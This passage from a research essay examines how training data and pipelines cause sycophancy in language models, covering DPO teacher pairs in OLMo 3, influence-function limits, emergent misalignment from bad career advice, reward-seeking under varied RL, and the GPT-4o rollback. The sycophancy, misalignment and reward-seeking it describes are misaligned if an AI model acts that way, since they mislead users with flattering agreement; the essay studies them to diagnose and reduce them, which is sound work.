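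These figures are also evidence against the idea that sound labels taught a broader habit of agreement. The agreeing response won 64 of the 100 pairs in the toy dataset, but in OLMo 3's data it won only 34 per cent of the pairs in which one response agreed and the other did not, so the same crude reward model would have learned from that data to penalise agreement.

### What the teachers passed on

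Blank and colleagues then reversed the labels on the two-teacher pairs, so that DPO favored the small model's responses. The rate of switching fell to 0.6 per cent. With the original labels, it was 35 per cent in the paper's main text and 38.1 per cent in its detailed results. The reversal also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 58 to 39 per cent, partly because many replies no longer gave a readable answer.

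The Bradley-Terry loss offers an explanation. Suppose teacher $C$ writes every preferred response and teacher $R$ every rejected one. Given two responses to the same prompt in unknown order, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $r(y)=\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. The best reward for these labels is therefore positive for any response the preferred teacher is more likely to write than the other teacher, and it grows with the ratio of the two probabilities. Qwen3-32B switched in 13.6 per cent of the tests and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6 per cent, so the reward is about 3.1 for giving in to the user and about −0.14 for not giving in. A student trained on this contrast can become more sycophantic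 than either teacher, as OLMo 3 did.

The derivation also applies to a separate reward model, so pairs of this kind might make a policy sycophantic through PPO or GRPO too, though Blank and colleagues did not test this. The data contain almost no conversations in which a user objects, so DPO must have carried something over to them from ordinary prompts. Neither the derivation nor the experiments show what it was.

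To test the explanation, they trained 15 more models with different pairs of teachers and predicted each student's sycophancy from the logarithm of the ratio between its teachers' rates. The prediction explained 76 per cent of the variance. Some of the reversals show why it is hard to separate sycophancy from general ability:

| Preferred teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Student's rate |
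|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when DPO favored the more sycophantic teacher, even though it was smaller. With the two Qwen teachers, the student became more sycophantic when DPO favored the larger teacher, even though it was slightly less sycophantic. So the ratio probably explains part of the effect, and some other difference between strong and weak teachers the rest.

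The comparison within each pair matters too. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate to only 21.3 per cent, while six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones raised it to between 32 and 45 per cent.

### The search for responsible pairs

Blank and colleagues first tried probe-based data attribution, a method that Xiao and Aranguri developed for finding the DPO pairs behind an unwanted behavior. It compares two directions in the model's activations:

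$$\text{score}(d)=\cos\big(\bar a_{\text{DPO}}-\bar a_{\text{SFT}},\;\; a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big)$$

The first direction is the average difference between the DPO model and the fine-tuned model on the evaluation questions, with each model processing its own answers. The second is the difference between the fine-tuned model's representations of the preferred and rejected responses in pair $d$. A high score means the pair points in the direction DPO moved the model.

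In distractor-triggered compliance, a model answers a dangerous request because it comes with harmless formatting instructions. In the original work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs cut this behavior by 63 per cent. For sycophancy, removing as many as 60,000 pairs had only weak effects.

This could mean that the sycophancy comes from the whole dataset, or that the scores picked the wrong pairs. The first direction captures every change DPO made to how the model handles those questions, and the model's readiness to give in may be a small part of those changes.

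They therefore tried a different method, logit-linear selection, which scores each pair of responses by how much a system prompt raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, adjusted for length. Their prompt described the model as yielding to social pressure, and it raised the rate of switching on 500 held-out questions from 22.6 to 38.6 per cent. The wording mattered, since a prompt calling the model "extremely sycophantic" raised the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

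Training on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points over training on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo 3's own training settings, there was no difference, and removing the top 25,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy either. But the method found pairs that increased sycophancy in Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data. Its failure on OLMo 3's two-teacher pairs is therefore more likely due to those pairs than to a general weakness of the method.

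Training on random subsets avoids the problem of ranking altogether:

| Random two-teacher pairs used for DPO | Rate of switching |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All, about 125,000 | 38.1% |

Training on about 75,000 random pairs was enough to match the sycophancy of the official DPO checkpoint, so a developer could discard more than 70 per cent of the full dataset without reducing sycophancy. But each run made a single pass over its data, so runs on smaller subsets also had fewer updates. The curve alone also cannot rule out a special group of pairs. If 5,000 pairs were responsible, a random 75,000 would include fewer than 1,500 of them on average, which might still be enough to produce the effect. The case for a diffuse cause depends on the curve together with the failed searches and the lack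 of visible sycophancy in the data.

Applying this to an on-policy run takes some caution, because DPO trains on fixed pairs, neither search used influence functions, and all the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning stage left OLMo 3's sycophancy almost unchanged, but its rewards came from checkable answers rather than a model of human preferences. An on-policy run could still have the same problem, in which a developer's choice of teachers causes the behavior while every individual pair looks harmless.

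### When removing one example changes nothing

Influence scores have a particular difficulty with examples that can replace one another. Return to the toy reward model that predicts a rating of $\theta$ times the degree of agreement. Suppose its training data include 50 identical responses with an agreement of 1 and a rating of 2, and nothing else that bears on $\theta$. Training minimises half the squared error, summed over the responses, plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ that keeps the parameter small. With $n$ copies the minimum is

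$$\theta^\star=\frac{2n}{n+1}$$

which is 1.961 for $n=50$. At this point each copy has a gradient of $1.961-2=-0.039$, and the total curvature is 51. The influence score for removing one copy is therefore $-0.039/51$, or about −0.0008.

| Copies removed | Sum of influence scores | Real change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |
| 25 | −0.019 | −0.038 |
| 45 | −0.035 | −0.294 |
| 49 | −0.038 | −0.961 |
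| 50 | −0.038 | −1.961 |

The score for a single copy is correct, but the scores for all 50 add up to only about a fiftieth of their joint effect, even though these copies are the only reason the reward model favors agreement. Deleting half of them and retraining would also make them seem unimportant, since $\theta$ would fall by only 2 per cent.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well summed influence scores predict the effect of removing a group of training examples and retraining. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups of related examples, containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the data. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The summed scores usually had the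 right sign but underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example.

The underestimate occurs because the influence formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, while removing a group also removes the curvature that the group contributed. Koh and colleagues therefore examined a correction that uses the curvature of the remaining data. In the toy model, the 50 gradients sum to −1.961 and the remaining curvature, which comes from the penalty alone, is 1. Dividing the sum by this curvature gives exactly the real change. The correction was also close to the real effect on most of their datasets, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group. They proved that the sum of individual influences underestimates the effect when the group consists of copies of one example, and that a stronger penalty limits the error. In the toy model, a penalty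 50 times as strong would reduce the error for removing all the copies from a factor of 51 to 2. They also constructed cases in which the pattern fails.

These results suggest ranking natural groups, such as all the pairs from one teacher or labeler, instead of individual examples. But they may not carry over to large neural networks, because logistic regression has a convex loss and large neural networks generally don't.

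*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses no gradients or Hessians. It treats the outcome of training as a function of which examples are present, with each example included at random. The best prediction that adds up a fixed contribution from each example has an error equal to the combined weight of all interactions between two or more examples. If similar training sets reliably produce similar outcomes, this error must be small, which helps explain why adding up individual effects often works on deep networks.

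An outcome that hardly changes also meets this condition. If we train the toy model on random halves of the 50 copies, $\theta$ is about 1.9 almost every time. A prediction that no copy matters would fit these runs very well but would be wrong about what happens when we remove all the copies. The linear datamodeling score doesn't detect this error because it uses random subsets, which almost never leave out a whole group of similar examples.

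Saunshi and colleagues report that estimating a group's effect by adding individual effects can produce an error that grows exponentially with the size of the group. Suppose a policy learns to agree if training includes at least one of ten interchangeable examples, each present with probability one half. A given example matters only when the other nine are absent, which happens on average once in 512 runs. The ten average effects add up to about 0.02, although removing all ten changes the outcome from 1 (the policy learns to agree) to 0 (it does not). Every additional interchangeable example halves the average effect of each one.

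### A case where the ranking worked

Even when a trait comes from a whole dataset, attribution can help change it if some examples contribute more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned.

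For the target function, they sampled ten answers to each prompt, had another language model rate them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that prompt. An investigator studying sycophancy could use a similar target, the sampled agreement rate. They then removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained the model with 12 combinations of initialisation and data order.

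Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the rate of misalignment. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it by 5 points, to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. The scores therefore helped predict the effects of retraining, but removing the most influential fifth left most of the misalignment in place.

The cause was spread across the dataset. When Paulo and colleagues divided the ranked data into tenths and trained a separate model on each, misalignment rose with predicted influence across most of the range. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data produced as much misalignment as training on all of it. The bad advice was thus highly redundant, which explains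 why deleting the worst fifth achieved so little.

The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models correlated much less, and sometimes negatively for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo 3's data with another model's scores was usually less effective than filtering it with OLMo 3's own. A list of harmful examples from one model may therefore be a poor guide to what caused the behavior in another.

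Several differences might explain why this search succeeded and the search through OLMo 3's preference pairs failed. Here, every example of bad advice visibly showed the problem, the dataset was about a fortieth of the size, the training was supervised, and the attribution method was different. Computing the same influence scores for the DPO pairs would show whether the method matters.

Data that resemble a trait may not produce it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features that made models misaligned when amplified, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the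 data mattered as well as the subject, so ranking documents by subject alone would have misidentified the cause.

### The mix of tasks as a cause

In reinforcement learning, the cause might be the variety of tasks in the run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which greater variety lets reward-seeking prevail even when it starts out very improbable.

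A simple count shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a run has 600 updates, all on one type of task. A habit rewarded only on that type and a habit rewarded on every type both get up to 600 chances to grow. If we instead divide the updates equally among 20 types of task, each specialised habit gets at most 30 chances, while the general habit still gets up to 600. Removing one type of task would leave the general habit with up to 570 chances.

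Sycophancy could be a general habit of this kind if the reward model slightly favors agreement on many subjects, though this applies a prediction about reward-seeking to a behavior it wasn't meant to cover. Each rollout in which agreement was rewarded would then have a small positive score, and no rollout or task would stand out. The scores would also not capture the variety of the tasks, which is a property of the whole set rather than of any one rollout.

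## Testing the blame by changing one thing and retraining

An influence score amounts to a prediction that the policy would agree with false claims less often without a certain preference pair, rollout or group of examples. To check this, the investigator removes that data, retrains and measures how often the new policy agrees with false claims. Retraining can also test causes that have no influence score, such as the variety of tasks in a run or the choice of reward model.

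### What a decisive test needs

Suppose an investigator suspects that 2,000 preference pairs caused the sycophancy. The investigator deletes them, trains a new reward model on the remaining pairs and repeats the whole reinforcement learning stage from the same base policy. The new policy must generate its own rollouts, so that the test measures recollection (Rege's term) rather than replay. Each repetition needs new seeds for the reward model and the policy, since both add noise.

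Deleting any 2,000 pairs would change the reward model a little. A second set of runs, or arm, therefore deletes 2,000 random pairs, and the evidence is the difference between the two arms. The random pairs should resemble the suspect pairs in everything except their scores. For every influential sentence that Dai, Zhou and colleagues deleted from the training corpus in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, their control deleted one of the same length and with similarly common words. A control for rollouts should also match the round and the gradient size. Otherwise the test might show only that large early updates matter, which is the confound Nautiyal found in the scores.

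Rollouts are harder to remove than preference pairs, because a run with a new seed never generates the suspect rollouts. The investigator can return to the checkpoint just before a suspect rollout's update, skip that update and continue training many times with different seeds. This tests the rollout's effect at that point in one run. To learn about runs in general, the investigator has to turn the suspicion into a rule, such as skipping every update that rewards a rollout for endorsing a false medical claim, and apply it throughout every run.

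A drop in sycophancy can also mean that the policy has stopped working. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, with several weightings of three reward terms. One weighting lowered the sycophancy score by 0.24 under one of the two test prompts, but the policy had collapsed onto a single answer, with accuracy near 0.50. A model that always gives the same answer never changes it to please the user, so the investigator should also measure accuracy and agreement with true claims.

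It helps to choose the main measure before the runs start. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) compared four ways of stabilising reinforcement learning. One had the best validation accuracy at step 40 and another reached the highest training reward, so anyone who chose the measure afterwards could have declared either the winner.

### How many runs it takes

The rates at which Nautiyal's three policies wrote the planted word, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7, have a standard deviation of 0.3, although only the seeds differed. If runs vary this much in both arms, the number of runs per arm is roughly

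$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the change the investigator wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, meaning a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the removal has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of size $\delta$. With $\sigma=0.3$, detecting a change of 0.3 takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 141.

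Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the rates followed a normal distribution, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation would start at 0.16 and extend past 0.5, the largest value possible for a rate. The plan changes a great deal over that range:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm to detect a change of 0.3 | Runs per arm to detect a change of 0.1 |
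|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.30 | 16 | 141 |
| 0.50 | 44 | 392 |

(The smallest of these numbers is slightly too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known.)

Testing each policy on more prompts would not reduce the variance much. Nautiyal used 20 prompts per policy, and chance variation across those prompts explains only about a twelfth of the variance. Most of the variance comes from training, so the standard deviation would be about 0.29 even with unlimited prompts.

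The spread between runs also depends on the behavior being measured. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent for each of two methods, and the standard deviation of the success rate was at most about 1 percentage point. With so little noise, three or four runs per arm could detect a change of 3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned another 35-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy varied by 7.7 points between seeds, more than any change to the data or recipe had produced. With those same seeds, the model always reasoned in the intended language, but it left out the requested answer line in 3 to 41 per cent of responses, depending on the seed. An investigator therefore has to measure how much sycophancy itself varies between runs.

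Repeating the comparison with different seeds matters even when a single result looks clear. Verma claimed from one seed that a compressed 4-bit number format did not reduce quality, then retracted the claim after working out how much results varied between seeds.

Runs in the two arms can share seeds and be compared in pairs. If the outcomes in a pair have a correlation of $r$, the number of pairs needed is multiplied by $1-r$. With $r=0.8$, detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 28 pairs instead of 141. Dai and colleagues paired their supervised runs by giving each retrained model the same initial parameters and data order as its reference model. On-policy training may weaken the correlation, because once two policies differ slightly, the same random numbers select different words and the rollouts drift apart. In Nautiyal's removal test, deleting random rollouts left the measured rate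 unchanged on all three seeds. This suggests that pairing helped there, although a test with 20 prompts cannot register a change smaller than 5 points.

Three seeds are too few, even with pairing. Dai and colleagues used an exact test that calculates how often the observed differences would all point the same way by chance. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/32 with five pairs but 1/8 with three, so three pairs would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold even if every difference pointed the same way.

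Comparing averages can also hide an effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified training examples that drastically changed the distribution of outcomes without necessarily changing the mean. Suppose every run agrees with false claims half the time. The developer then removes some training data and retrains, and now half the runs agree 10 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, but the developer now has an even chance of training a very sycophantic model. Plotting each run separately would show the split.

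### What researchers have retrained so far

With 16 runs per arm, testing one group of preference pairs requires training 32 reward models and 32 policies. Studies have therefore retrained only part of the pipeline, or replaced sycophancy with something simpler.

| Study | What the researchers retrained | What this leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | A reward model, after reversing suspect labels | Whether a policy trained against it would be less sycophantic |
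| *RL-IF* | Two consecutive PPO rounds for simulated robots, with fresh rollouts | Language models and full-length runs |
| Nautiyal | A GRPO run without the rollouts that had received a bonus for a planted word | Behaviors without a marker word, and rewards from human preferences |
| Blank and colleagues | DPO models, on filtered, reversed and random sets of preference pairs | Separate reward models and on-policy training |

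None of these experiments removed suspect preference pairs, retrained the reward model and then trained a policy against it.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* gives an idea of how much computing retraining takes, even without reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues trained five reference models of 67 million parameters, then 270 more to check the influence scores by removing data. Removing 60,000 influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing matched random ones for all 15 grammatical patterns and all five reference models, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points. Training the 275 models took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, whereas fitting and computing the scores took 190 hours on slower ones. The researchers say they lacked the resources for such a check at a larger scale. A 3-billion-parameter policy is about 45 times as large, and training it also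 requires a reward model and rollouts.

Checking a whole ranking of influence scores is more demanding than testing one group. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), Vary and colleagues give a formula for how far noise between seeds lowers the measured correlation (here the ordinary one, not the rank correlation):

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. For their image classifier, $\lambda$ was about 3.4. If a policy's average rate of agreement had a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds and 0.1 from the choice of subset, $\lambda$ would be 9. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.16 with one run per subset and 0.30 with five, so good scores could look almost useless. Vary and colleagues can correct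 for this with as few as two runs per subset, at least in supervised training.

### Swapping a whole component

Replacing a component can have a much larger effect than deleting a few examples, so the effect may take fewer runs to detect. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, most of the evidence that this kind of training increases sycophancy is observational, and it is often unclear whether the reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction is responsible. Changing the reward while keeping the algorithm fixed would also help to separate these possible causes.

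*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained a model to resist sycophancy using a reward made of five terms, then removed each term in turn and retrained from the same checkpoint. Without the term for resisting pressure, the model's resistance collapsed while other measures stayed largely stable. Removing another term made the model follow the supplied context less faithfully. The experiment identified what reduced sycophancy, and an investigator could remove suspect reward terms in the same way to test whether they cause it.

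In their GRPO experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the whole rubric, the written instructions that the judge follows when it scores rollouts. For each of their 20 hand-picked values, Claude Opus was given a prompt that did not mention sycophancy and wrote a rubric emphasising the value. A paired rubric gave priority to the value's opposite. The researchers trained one policy for 1,000 steps under each of the 40 rubrics and one under a neutral rubric, all with the same settings. Their validity-aware grader then measured inappropriate agreement on more than 3,300 test prompts.

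| Rubric used in training | Runs | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 20 | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 1 | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value | 20 | 36.93% |

About two-thirds of the 2.95-point gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics is a rise above the neutral policy, and the rest is a fall below it, but this split relies on a single neutral run. The gap grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500.

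The emphasised rubric led to more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs. If the rubrics made no difference and the noise in each pair were independent, the probability of this would be about one in a million, so these rubrics almost certainly changed the policy. The results for individual values are much less certain. Supportiveness had the largest gap, 5.98 points, but this comes from one run per rubric, and the error bars cover variation between test prompts, not between seeds. The largest of 20 noisy gaps is also likely to be an overestimate.

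Some rubrics came close to explicitly rewarding sycophancy. The one for social harmony favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values to see what happens without such a selection. Emphasizing self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing clinical precision or intellectual objectivity reduced it. Since a rubric can raise or lower sycophancy, we can't infer a typical rubric's effect from the figure of 2.95 points.

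Because the judge in this experiment used a written rubric, there are no preference pairs for an influence function to score. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the training did not use their human preference labels. An influence function could still score the rollouts, but those scores would show how the policy learned from the judge, not why the judge favored agreement. To investigate that, an investigator could delete one sentence of the rubric at a time and retrain.

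### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed several components at once. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement OpenAI published after the rollback, attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The longer post-mortem also named memory and fresher data, "among others".

OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part", and thought the new signal from users' clicks had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The post does not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

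Neither post reports how any single change affected sycophancy. OpenAI says that it often tests adjustments independently before combining them, but none of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so those tests were unlikely to show this. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, which supports blaming the update as a whole but doesn't show how much each change contributed.

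Even good tests of each change alone might have missed the problem. In an invented example, suppose the main reward scores correction 1 point higher than agreement, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards agreement by 0.4 points. The table applies the formula for an ideally optimised policy, with strong optimisation pressure ($b=10$) and a base policy that agrees half the time.

| Changes included | Reward gap in favor of agreement | Agreement after training |
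|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | Less than 0.01% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 12% |
| All three | +0.2 | 88% |

Adding any one of the three changes to the old pipeline raises agreement by about 0.2 points, so a developer would judge all three safe. Removing any one from the new pipeline lowers agreement by 76 points, so each would look like the main cause. OpenAI's account, in which several changes combined to produce sycophancy, has this structure. However, the toy changes all act through the reward, and memory and fresher data may not.

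An investigator who suspects such a combination should train with all eight combinations of the three changes. With four runs per combination, or 32 in total, each change is present in 16 runs and absent in 16. If the standard deviation is 0.3, this gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 for any one of the changes. Detecting whether two changes reinforce each other takes more runs, about 128 if the presence of one alters the effect of the other by 0.3.

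### From components to single examples

Before testing any suspected cause, the investigator should train the unchanged pipeline several times to measure how much sycophancy varies by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends running this check before any other comparison, and its own check took only one additional run. All runs should use the same software, because Verma traced one failure to reproduce a result to a changed software library, not to the seed.

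The next step is to swap whole components, such as the reward model, the judge's rubric, the base policy or the mix of prompts. A good control for a new reward model is one trained on the same data as the old one, with a different seed. If the policy becomes less sycophantic with the new reward model but not with the control, the investigator can search the old reward model's preference data and the language model it was built on. If only a different base policy helps, scoring preference pairs is probably a waste of time.

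The investigator can remove groups of examples from a component that matters and retrain. Natural groups, such as all the pairs from one labeler, teacher model or topic, should come first because they do not depend on influence scores. The investigator can then test the scores by comparing the effect of removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data with the effect of removing a matched random tenth. If none of these removals has much effect, more than one group may be enough to produce the behavior, and training on each group alone could show whether it is.

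| Test | What a clear fall in sycophancy supports | What to say if there is no clear fall |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a component | The old component contributed, given the rest of the pipeline | Any effect is probably smaller than the test could detect, or another component compensates |
| Remove a group | The group contributed as a whole, though some members may be harmless | The group may still matter if the remaining data teach the same thing |
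| Remove a single example | The example mattered on average, or in one run if all the repetitions started from the same checkpoint | Very little, because most single effects are smaller than the noise |

A result without a clear difference should come with a confidence interval. With 16 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the measured difference. If the two arms have the same average, the removal could still have lowered agreement by 20 percentage points.

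Single examples come last because their effects are usually so small. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that noise from initialisation and batching often hides the influence of one example, though in rare cases the influence was consistent despite the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024, and needed 2,550 runs to average over 50 seeds. For a policy as variable as Nautiyal's, detecting a change of 0.001 would take about 1.4 million runs per arm.

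A rollout from early in training can be an exception. If the policy almost never flatters users and one highly rewarded piece of flattery makes it start doing so regularly, skipping that update could change the rest of the run. The investigator can test this by branching from the checkpoint just before the update, which avoids repeating the earlier rounds and needs no new reward model. If sycophancy usually develops in the branches that include the update but not in those that skip it, the rollout helped cause the behavior in this run, though with another seed the policy might have produced the same flattery a few rounds later.
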